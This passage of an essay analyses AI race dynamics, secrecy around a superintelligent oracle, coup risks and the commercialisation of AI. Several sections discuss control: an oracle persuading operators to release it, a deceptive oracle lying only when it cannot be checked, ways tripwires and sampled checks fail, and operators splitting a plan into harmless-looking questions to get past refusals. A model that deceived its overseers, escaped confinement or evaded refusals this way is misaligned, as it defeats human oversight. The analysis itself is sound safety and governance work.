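| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A larger *μ* means that skill matters more and risk-taking less, which makes every case safer. Total ignorance is always safest, a surprising result for which the paper became known. But the table doesn't support secrecy in general, because teams that know only their own capability run a higher risk than teams that know everything when enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 1.

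When capabilities are private, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rare as the range of capability widens. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share information when skill matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private when skill matters more or enmity is higher.

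A project with an oracle could not choose the safest case, in which teams do not know their own capability, because it would need that knowledge to judge whether it had time to use its lead. The 2013 paper described real teams as close to total ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how difficult AI would be. Developers can now test their models and compare them with their competitors' products, so they know far more.

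The three cases also leave out the one that *Thinking inside the box* describes, in which rivals do not know that the project exists. Under the same rules, if the follower in the two-team example thinks it is alone, it has no reason to cut corners and chooses complete safety. The leader can do the same and still win by 0.2, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to zero. This is the strongest argument for complete secrecy in the model, but it works only if there are no other competitors and only until the follower suspects that it has a rival.

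More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 and nobody's capability known, the risk is zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five. The paper therefore recommends that teams merge, which conflicts with Yudkowsky's warning about merging with a less secure project. The paper also concedes in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach agreements.

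### Time to pause

The model treats safety as a single choice made before the race ends, while Bostrom, in a 2017 paper, considered what a leader might need to do near the finish. If everyone has the same algorithms, projects differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are likely to be close together. Bostrom thought this would take away two options the leader might need.

The leader might have to stop improving its AI while it works on control. If the control work took six months and could begin only when the rest of the system was complete, a leader two weeks ahead would have to let its rivals overtake it or continue without the controls. The leader might also need a safety method that makes its AI less effective, perhaps a hundred times slower. It could accept this for a while if it had a long lead, but not if a competitor with a faster, less safe system were close behind.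 An oracle already has this kind of handicap because people must carry out its answers.

Bostrom thought projects should share safety techniques as long as this did not reveal too much else, and be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. A competitor that expects to benefit from the leader's success has less reason to rush. He thought openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might make the race worse, as in the 2013 model.

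He thought the timing of publication mattered for science and code. A method published long before superintelligence would probably have spread by then anyway, so the leader would lose little by publishing it early. A project could therefore begin openly and close later. But if it can close at any time, its early openness is not a convincing promise to share the benefits.

He also modelled who gains from secrecy. In the model, building an AI takes several key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a constant rate. If a lone researcher has about a 9.5 per cent chance of finding a given idea in time, a group of ten has a 63 per cent chance, about 6.6 times as high. If others have published all but one of the ideas, the group is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If nobody publishes and each side must find three ideas for itself, the group is about 290 times as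 likely to succeed (6.6 cubed).

A small secret team therefore does best when everyone else publishes their research. It can build on that work, add the missing idea and keep the result secret. If its rivals stop publishing too, the largest group has the advantage. A secret team would also have trouble hiring, since many researchers want to publish and build a reputation.

### When rivals need to see each other

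In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later modeled states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They found that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety. They also found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning, as it would in a race for a decisive strategic advantage.

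The 2013 formula illustrates both effects. With enmity of 0.5, a known gap of 0.5 allows the leader complete safety, but a known gap of 0.05 allows a safety level of only 0.1. A project with a huge lead might therefore make the race safer by proving how far ahead it is, at least if no government seizes it in response. Secrecy is most useful to a leader that is only slightly ahead, but such a leader is also the least able to use it.

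A leader with useful knowledge could also trade it. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper finds that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it does depends on the size of the gap between the two sides. An oracle could supply discoveries to trade, such as medicines or better batteries, but the leader would have to reveal that it had something worth bargaining for.

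*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, suggests that a leader might not always need to hide. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. This gives the leader some time to make the technology safer.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make the most direct case against hidden progress. They wrote after the heads of several AI companies publicly supported slowing development so that safety research could catch up. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

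If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they may slow down out of self-interest, without any government forcing them. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Each can hold back because it would see the other speeding up and could respond.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay. If safety research advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly starts racing can gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. A longer delay increases this gain, which makes it harder for both firms to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for firms that would each stop if the other did. When they cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other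 will give up first.

These results differ from those of 2013 largely because the firms can react to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives it a reason to take risks. When firms can change speed as they go, they can use the same knowledge to check that the other is holding back. The older model fits a takeoff that lasts a few days, when nobody has time to respond, while the newer ones fit a race that lasts months or years, which is closer to what has happened so far.

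### Could a project keep its secrets?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known attempt to keep a strategic technology secret. It employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were helping to make. Germany never learned how far the work had got, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and several other spies passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Stalin already knew about the project when President Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

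In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet bomb programme. A modern AI project that suddenly stopped publishing on a promising subject would risk revealing its secret work in the same way.

Spying did not remove the American lead at once, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A stolen AI might spread much faster, since a rival project would probably already have enough suitable computers to run it.

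The British discoverers of public-key cryptography kept a much smaller secret for far longer. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the government's communications agency GCHQ, worked out the method of encryption now called RSA. The following year his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ did not acknowledge their work publicly until 1997.

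But academics had long since found both methods independently. GCHQ kept its secret for more than twenty years, but was ahead for only about two years on key exchange and five on RSA. Even security good enough to prevent copying cannot stop someone else from having the same idea. Independent discovery is especially likely when many capable people are working on the same problem, as they are in AI.

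A project with as many workers as the Manhattan Project will probably leak to a determined state, but in 2014 Bostrom thought an AI project might be more like the small British group. He pointed out that an ordinary software project could serve as a front, and that only skilled people examining its code could tell what it was really doing. Intelligence agencies could examine only a few suspicious projects this way. But he thought they could identify many of the most capable researchers, since they usually leave a public record of their interests.

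Frontier AI projects have since grown closer to the Manhattan Project in scale. Satellites can photograph their data centres, so a leading project would have trouble hiding its existence from a major government. It might still hide how capable its newest system is, since a data centre looks much the same from above whether it runs a chatbot or a superintelligent oracle.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would not let such a project finish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected a state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI to sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. They called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction",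 after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and thought the major powers were already in it. Fudenberg and Koh list the proposal among ideas for sustaining US-China cooperation through the threat of sabotage.

If they are right, a leader whose project became known might soon lose its data centres. The proposal therefore supports the fears of the early writers, who expected outsiders to attack an oracle project. But it assumes that rivals can tell when a project is becoming dangerous, and critics object that such progress is hard to observe. Spies can count chips much more easily than they can judge a new algorithm. A better algorithm might greatly improve a system without new hardware, and if the last stage of development took only weeks, a government might not have time to confirm what was happening and agree on a response.

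False alarms are another problem. Suppose one in fifty large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and a state's intelligence service flags 90 per cent of such bids but also 10 per cent of harmless projects. For every fifty projects, it would raise about 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so roughly five alarms in six would be wrong. If the state attacked after every alarm, it would mostly hit harmless projects, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late.

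Secrecy could put the project at greater risk, because a government that cannot see inside a rival's data centres may assume the worst and attack on suspicion. A project with nothing to hide would therefore have good reason to allow inspections, but one that planned to use its oracle against its rivals could not. It would have to keep the secret by telling as few people as possible, which would leave the oracle in the hands of a very small group.

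## Who asks the questions and who checks them

The oracle's operators are the people best placed to give a secret project away. Suppose each of them has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others. A team of five would have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping it for a year, a team of twenty about 67 per cent, and a team of two hundred less than 2 per cent.

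A small team also gives the oracle fewer people to manipulate. Bostrom thought an oracle with superhuman social skills might need very few words to get its operators to do what it wanted. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky tested a human version of this by playing a confined AI in typed conversations with five volunteers who were determined not to release it. Three of them let him out. He never published the conversations, and five games are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but they suggest that people can overestimate their ability to resist persuasion.

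Limiting how many operators read the answers helps most when any one of them could do the damage alone. If each of five operators has a 10 per cent chance of falling for a manipulative answer, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will. If nothing can happen until all five agree, the answer has to fool all of them, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. The real chance of fooling all five would be much higher, because an argument that persuades one operator will probably persuade the next. A participant in *Superintelligence 15* compared this arrangement to a nuclear launch that needs several people to act together, and asked how anyone could know that all of them were honest.

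### What the early writers feared from operators

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong and his co-authors, calls operators error-prone and "power-hungry". It also says the race to build an oracle is likely to favour people who cut corners. If so, the first operators will be less cautious than typical scientists, because the most cautious projects will already have fallen behind.

Bostrom warned that the power an oracle gives its operators "might be illegitimate". Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on the reading group's notes, wrote that aggressive, narcissistic leaders are far from rare and that institutions normally restrain them. A secret project is beyond the reach of most of those institutions. Naff thought this counted against oracles and in favour of a machine that could refuse a genocidal command.

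An oracle serves whoever asks the question. A sovereign is harder to hijack, and Bostrom pointed out that its builders could also give no person or group special influence over the outcome. They might tell it to do whatever is fairest without knowing what that would be. People who cannot tell whether they will gain or lose have less reason to fight over the plan. But the builders also have to be trustworthy when they write the sovereign's instructions, so this solution moves the problem of trust to an earlier date.

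Bostrom also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. Scientists and engineers built the atomic bomb, but they answered to the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to American voters, who were then about a tenth of the world's adults. Secrecy weakened the voters' control, since they could not object to a project they had never heard of. A hidden private project would lack even this formal chain of control.

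### Four rules for questions

Armstrong and his co-authors considered several ways to limit what operators could do with an oracle. One was to publish the list of questions so that outsiders could object before the operators asked them. A hidden project cannot do this, because even an anonymous list would reveal that someone had an oracle, and a question about disabling a competitor's computers would reveal much more. The project could leave a sealed list with a lawyer and publish it years later. That might discourage some abuses, but outsiders still could not object before the questions were asked.

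Another proposal was to hold a vote and ask a question only if nine-tenths of the voters approved. A hidden project cannot hold a public vote any more than it can keep a public list. It could hold the vote among its own staff, but a small electorate is a less reliable check than a large one. Suppose a fifth of the public would oppose a question. Ten staff chosen at random from the public would have only a 62 per cent chance of including the two or more objectors needed to block it. With a hundred voters, the chance of a veto would be over 99 per cent. A leader who picks the staff can make a veto much less likely.

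A secret team could more easily follow the third rule, to ask only questions whose answers people can check and whose effects they can reverse. It could ask for a better battery, test a prototype, and abandon the design if the prototype caught fire. But the plan to stop rival projects depends on an act with lasting effects, which this rule would forbid. Knowledge is also hard to reverse, because operators who have read a weapon design cannot choose to forget it.

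The fourth rule applies to the oracle itself, which would decline questions whose answers would cause great disruption. This rule also works in secret, at least until the operators remove it. They would have a reason to do so, since shutting down every rival would be extremely disruptive and the oracle would refuse to tell them how. They might also get around the refusal by dividing the plan into harmless-looking questions about electricity supplies, shipping and company law.

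### Checks that need no outsiders

Bostrom suggested several checks that a secret project could use. In one, the project builds several oracles with slightly different programs and information, prevents them from communicating, and shows the operators an answer only if all the oracles agree. Oracles that were trying to mislead people would be unlikely to choose the same false answer, because there are many to choose from. This protection is weaker if the oracles learned from nearly the same data, because they may then share the same errors.

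The project could also check a random sample of answers. If one answer in twenty were false, thoroughly checking sixty would give the project about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false answer. But Bostrom noted that a deceptive oracle might lie only when it expected that nobody could verify the answer. Sampling would therefore help with battery designs, which can be tested, but much less with a plan for stopping every rival.

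Another safeguard is a tripwire, an automatic test that shuts the machine down if it detects dangerous activity. For example, engineers might install a fake internet connection that triggers a shutdown if the machine tries to use it. Bostrom warned that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers make a token change and switch the machine back on. In a very small team, the person who wants to restart the machine may also decide whether the investigation into the shutdown is complete.

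These methods all check the oracle's answers or behaviour, so they would not stop an operator from asking an honest oracle how to take control of the country.

### The problem of conspirators

The operators might restrain one another. Bostrom uses an example to explain why a group able to seize power might decide not to. Suppose a hundred people are in this position and any majority can exclude the rest. Sixty of them could take power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has good reason to uphold the existing rules.

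If the conspirators think ahead, the process may stop early. Two people with equal power are safe from each other because neither has a majority. In a group of three, any two can expel the third. In a group of four, all three of the others must agree to expel someone, and one of those three would be expelled next. If nobody will accept that risk, a group of four is safe. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are also safe, so a hundred conspirators might shrink to sixty-four and stop there.

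This calculation assumes that everyone has equal power, which is unlikely in a project built around one machine. A person who controls the only terminal may be able to defy a majority, especially if they can ask the oracle which colleagues are wavering and how to win them over. Bostrom noted that a single AI pursuing its own aims would not face this problem, because it has no colleagues who might turn on it.

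Secrecy gives the members some protection from one another, because anyone who loses out can threaten to expose the project. The others therefore have to keep everyone reasonably content. This protection lasts only while the project needs to stay hidden. Once the leaders are ready to act, exposure matters much less to them, and the people they exclude may have no other recourse. The members will also have spent years deceiving governments and colleagues, which prepares them poorly for upholding rules.

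### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. Its starting point is that even dictators need other people. Soldiers sometimes refuse to support a coup, and employees report wrongdoing. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader would no longer need their consent.

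"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main sources of risk. AI systems that replace staff might obey only one leader, systems that appear to serve the public might have a secret loyalty, and a few people might have exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup. The first two are most dangerous when AI acts inside armies and governments, which a confined oracle cannot do. The third fits a private oracle very closely, because an oracle could supply a political strategy, a propaganda campaign or a list of weaknesses in a constitution as text.

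Davidson and his co-authors suggest that a leader might first consider a coup after asking a model without safeguards for advice and learning that a coup was the best way to achieve some other aim. In their fictional example, the head of a US government AI project fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use. Like an oracle, it only answers his question, and its answer is to build a secret loyalty into all future systems.

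They also listed as a possible motive the belief that failing to seize power would lead to a global catastrophe. People who planned to use an oracle to stop all dangerous AI projects would start with roughly that belief. They might be sincere, which would make their colleagues less likely to object.

Operators who keep their oracle confined still depend on other people to some extent, as Tegmark's Omegas did. But most of the Omegas' employees did not know whom they were helping, so they had little chance to refuse. Operators could also replace such employees altogether by building a genie from the oracle's code, so the limit on their power lasts only as long as they choose to keep the AI confined.

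Access might narrow gradually, without anyone planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues expected companies to restrict their most dangerous systems for good reasons, and chief executives to demand exemptions for themselves. Once AI could do most of the research, fewer employees would need to use the newest model. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* (2026) thought a leading company might limit access to a secret group of its own staff that excluded even its safety researchers.

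The remedy that Davidson and his co-authors proposed depends on the ability in question:

| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Design weapons | Few people, under the oversight of several government bodies |
| Find and exploit security flaws | First the people defending critical systems, later a wider group |
| Carry out AI research | The project's employees and auditors |
| Plan strategy | As many people as possible, or at least staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

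A hidden oracle project would have the most trouble with the last row, advice on outmanoeuvring rivals, because that advice loses much of its value when the rivals can get it too. An oracle that could do all four tasks would also need different access rules for different questions, and someone would have to decide which rule applied.

They also wanted AI systems to refuse to help with coups, even when a senior executive asks. They recognised that misuse may not be apparent from a single conversation, because lobbying is legal and people look for security flaws to fix them as well as to exploit them. They therefore proposed keeping records of who asked what and having other people review the patterns later. This is a more practical version of the rule that an oracle should decline disruptive questions. It could work inside a secret project, provided the leader could not edit the records or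 dismiss the reviewers.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for a single national project: a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. The team could work without telling the public anything, but it would still need someone outside the project to report to, such as a court or a legislative committee. A company hiding its work from its own government has nobody like that to report to.

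### What a few dozen people might miss

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Kokotajlo set out the scientific case against relying on a small circle. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expected its developers to keep it secret for some months while using it to build even more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the AGI was trustworthy, and a similarly small number of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

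He compared this to the Manhattan Project, when some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expected an AI project to face equally serious decisions but to rely more on guesswork. The physicists could work from known laws of nature, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI will acquire in training. Kokotajlo also thought officials would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one might leak the secret.

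He also expected the project's leaders to tell the US president, even if their motives were bad. A president who learned about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. Telling the government would therefore let more people know about the project without necessarily adding an independent check.

Kokotajlo once thought openness would be harmful because it would intensify the race and help someone less careful to win. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public did not, just as Stalin had known more about the atomic bomb than Congress did. On this view, secrecy may keep out scientists who could have found a mistake without stopping the spies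 it was meant to stop.

He suggested that companies publish the test results of their best internal systems and their reasons for believing those systems are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, and employees could criticise its safety arguments without asking permission. Nobody outside would receive a copy of the model. He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Ten thousand researchers is more than 300 times the size of a team of thirty, though most would have less time and information.

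He conceded that the same small group would still make the final decisions, though it would hear from more people first. Wider consultation may be enough to catch a technical mistake, but it gives outsiders no vote on how the leaders use their power.

### The case for a careful few

The best reply to Davidson and Kokotajlo is that wider access also spreads dangerous answers. Suppose an oracle has explained how to make a new disease. If ten thousand people can read the answer and each has a one in 100,000 chance of using it, the chance of a catastrophe is nearly 10 per cent. Five readers would create the same risk only if each were about two thousand times as likely to use it. It is better to keep an answer like this secret.

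On LessWrong, readers of Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* worried that published results might show competitors which research was worth copying and help them raise money, and that access to the model might let them train their own systems on its outputs. One reader replied that investors and people in the industry already mostly know what is happening, so secrecy mainly keeps the public from responding.

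The readers disagreed less about misuse once they considered the monitoring. One suggested limiting each researcher's use and having people, with AI assistance, examine about one conversation in a thousand. If ten thousand researchers each had a hundred conversations a day, reviewers would have a thousand to read each day, which a modest team could manage. Limited access already has some precedent. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and people who defend computer networks.

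Another reader doubted that any arrangement could prevent a small group from holding power. In this reader's view, whoever decides a superintelligence's goals holds the power, so developers who hand that decision to a president only change which few people hold it. The reader knew of no reliable way to combine the wishes of everyone on Earth. The most hopeful case was a group that mixed idealists with selfish people. The selfish members would have to act as if they cared about everyone, in case the idealists united against them, and they might keep up the act long enough for it to shape the machine's goals. This is a more hopeful version of Bostrom's problem of conspirators, but it depends on who gets into the group.

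Bostrom could also imagine a benign use of a decisive strategic advantage. He was not sure that anyone would have a convincing moral objection if the leader persuaded other countries to disarm peacefully and replaced their rivalries with a fair, representative world government. Yudkowsky argued for strict secrecy, but he also wanted a trustworthy chain of command and a real commitment to the common good, so neither writer was defending whichever group got there first.

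A small, careful team could therefore be safer than an open race among careless ones. It could take months over a suspicious answer, refuse tempting questions and keep dangerous designs away from people who would misuse them. But outsiders cannot tell such a team from one that only believes it is careful, and the team itself may not know which it is. It could get better evidence by showing its safety work to critics who do not depend on it for their jobs. It could do this without publishing any dangerous answers, but it would have to admit that it had an oracle.

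## How selling AI to the public removes the plan's conditions

The plan needs a project that keeps its AI to itself, but the companies that now lead in AI sell access to their models. They adopted this practice gradually, mainly because they needed money.

### From open research to paid access

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and asked whether his firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. Altman also wanted the technology to belong to the world, so he probably had in mind the project's concentration of talent more than its secrecy.

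That December the two men became co-chairs of a new non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish, to share any patents with the world and to collaborate freely with other institutions. The founders could promise this because they did not yet think they would need customers. Backers had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

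Within a month the founders were privately discussing how long OpenAI should stay open. On 2 January 2016 (UPI, 2024), its research director, Ilya Sutskever, sent the others a message about an article on fast takeoff that argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with plenty of computers. Sutskever thought that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Everyone should benefit from the finished AI, he wrote, but OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange after he sued the company. In a longer quotation in VentureBeat, Sutskever still favoured sharing everything in the short term, "for recruitment purposes". A year later, Bostrom wrote more generally that a project can begin openly and close as it nears its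 goal.

Funding turned out to be a bigger problem than openness. In early 2017 the founders concluded that building a human-level AI would require vast amounts of computing, which would cost billions of dollars a year. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model and published only a much smaller version. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any passage in coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce fake news or spam. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so while people discussed the dangers. It then released larger versions in stages.

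Two recent master's graduates soon recreated the withheld model, according to a Wired article quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020). By the time OpenAI released the full version, after withholding it for nine months, other groups had already published larger models, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was a small test of secrecy under unfavourable conditions, since OpenAI had published a technical paper and the model was cheap to copy.

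When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the company wrote that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. TechTalks quotes this passage and notes that the company's next step was to launch a product. From June 2020, approved customers could send text over the internet to GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) explained that it sold access and kept the model itself private because the fees would pay for research, few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it.

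An AI sold through online access resembles an oracle, because it stays on its owner's computers and affects outsiders only through its answers. But the customers choose the questions, and by September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 removed most of the remaining barriers. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a "research preview" and described it as part of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. Some staff bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023). A million people tried it within five days. By December 2026 more than a billion people were using AI.

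### The cost of a leading project

Tegmark's Omega Team started with a single room of machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first disclosed its costs in detail in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. The table draws on two reports about that filing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the half-year figures minus those for the second quarter.

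| Period | Revenue, billions of dollars | Computing, billions of dollars | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.07 |

In early 2025 Anthropic spent two dollars on computing for every dollar its customers paid, so investors had to cover the difference. A year later the ratio had reversed. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to roughly $17 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

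The computing bill is an upper limit on the cost of training, because it also includes running the models for customers, which a secret project would not have to do. But even a small part of the bill is far more than donors or a few discreet backers usually provide. At the second quarter's rate of spending, the roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised in donations would have covered the whole bill for about two days, or training alone for about three weeks if training was only a tenth of the bill.

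Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each in Anthropic's November IPO, about 956 million of them from the company and the rest from existing shareholders. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also raising $26 billion privately at the same price. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had by then signed deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Forlini had counted between $542 billion and $567 billion in the October filing, so the total either grew quickly or depends heavily on what one includes.

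A company that raises money on this scale has to disclose details of its business. Anthropic's prospectus runs to more than 300 pages. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers the company's losses, its reliance on a few large customers, and incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Investors wanted this information because it affects the value of the shares, but foreign governments and rivals can read it too.

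Some rivals can also observe an AI company more closely because they supply its computing. Anthropic rents most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in the company, buy its products and compete with it. It warned investors that these suppliers might "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs. Nearly half of its revenue passes through their online marketplaces. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres that other partners will run for it, which should reduce this dependence, but it would still need landlords, power companies and chip suppliers.

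An AI company needs customers for as long as its computing contracts last. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay for its computing even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. It therefore has to keep offering them models at least as good as its competitors'.

Commercial funding exposes a project's existence and size and gives outsiders a fair idea of its progress, but it doesn't force a company to reveal how its models work or what its own staff ask them. A government could avoid this exposure by paying for a project out of taxes, as Kokotajlo suggested, though it would still have trouble hiding the data centres.

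### What a product shows to rivals and governments

Releasing a model proves that its capabilities are achievable. Before GPT-2, few people outside the field had seen a program write a coherent page of text. According to OpenAI's six-month review, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented a similar model, GROVER, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

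Commercial success may attract more competition than a technical result does. The 2020 forum post *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial performances of the GPT-3 API?* raised the concern that showing strong sales might encourage competitors to invest in large models. ChatGPT later had this effect on Google. When it was released, Google was already testing a chatbot called LaMDA, and its sister company DeepMind had one comparable to ChatGPT, called Sparrow, which it had decided not to release for safety reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Both companies learned little from ChatGPT about what was technically possible, but they learned how many people wanted a chatbot, and within about ten weeks Google had announced a public one.

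A project could avoid this by releasing nothing, but it would then find it harder to hire. Emails that OpenAI later published show that one of its founders urged the others in early 2016 to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent" would take notice. Investors also need to see results to be convinced.

AI products also help governments, because officials can test them without spying. Governments also get years of warning. OpenAI testified to Congress about artificially generated media in 2019, and when it first announced GPT-2, it advised governments to monitor how AI spreads and measure what it can do. A state that fears a hostile takeoff no longer has to guess whether powerful AI is coming, so it is harder for any project to surprise the world.

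The warning is incomplete, though. A product shows only the minimum its developer can do, and steady, small product improvements may leave people less alert than one shocking demonstration would.

### When everyone can ask

An oracle's owners get the most from its answers when nobody else has a similar machine. Suppose a company's model makes its staff ten times as productive. If its rivals have no AI, each of its workers produces ten times as much as one of theirs. If the rivals have a model that makes their staff eight times as productive, each of the company's workers produces only 1.25 times as much.

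The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's "superpowers", which require an AI to be substantially better at something than the rest of civilisation combined. The rest of civilisation now includes a billion AI users and the AI they use. Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar project would need a 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete everyone else. If widely available AI doubled everyone else's productivity, the project would need a 20,000-fold gain.

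Strategic advice loses the most value, because a competitor can ask a similar model for a counter-plan. A new battery still works when others know how to make it, so scientific answers keep more of their value, though another company might reach the same design a few weeks later.

Selling access also changes who the operators are. In 2020 OpenAI reviewed how open-ended and risky each customer's proposed application was, which was possible with thousands of customers. Anthropic has estimated that between 5 and 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On its revenue for the first nine months, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Even a seller that watches for misuse often learns what its customers wanted only after giving them answers.

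A private oracle gave its owner an advantage because nobody else had one, and the owner loses that advantage with any model it sells to the public. Access is still unequal, because some customers can pay for far more computing than others, and sellers can refuse particular questions or countries.

### Copying, departures and distillation

A leader that sells its model also makes the model easier to imitate. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions and tasks through its ordinary paid interface, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower does not need to see the leader's program or know how the leader trained the model.

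This can cost far less than original research. If a long answer costs ten cents, ten million answers cost $1 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every 23 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The follower must still pay for its own training, and it can copy only what the leader sells.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

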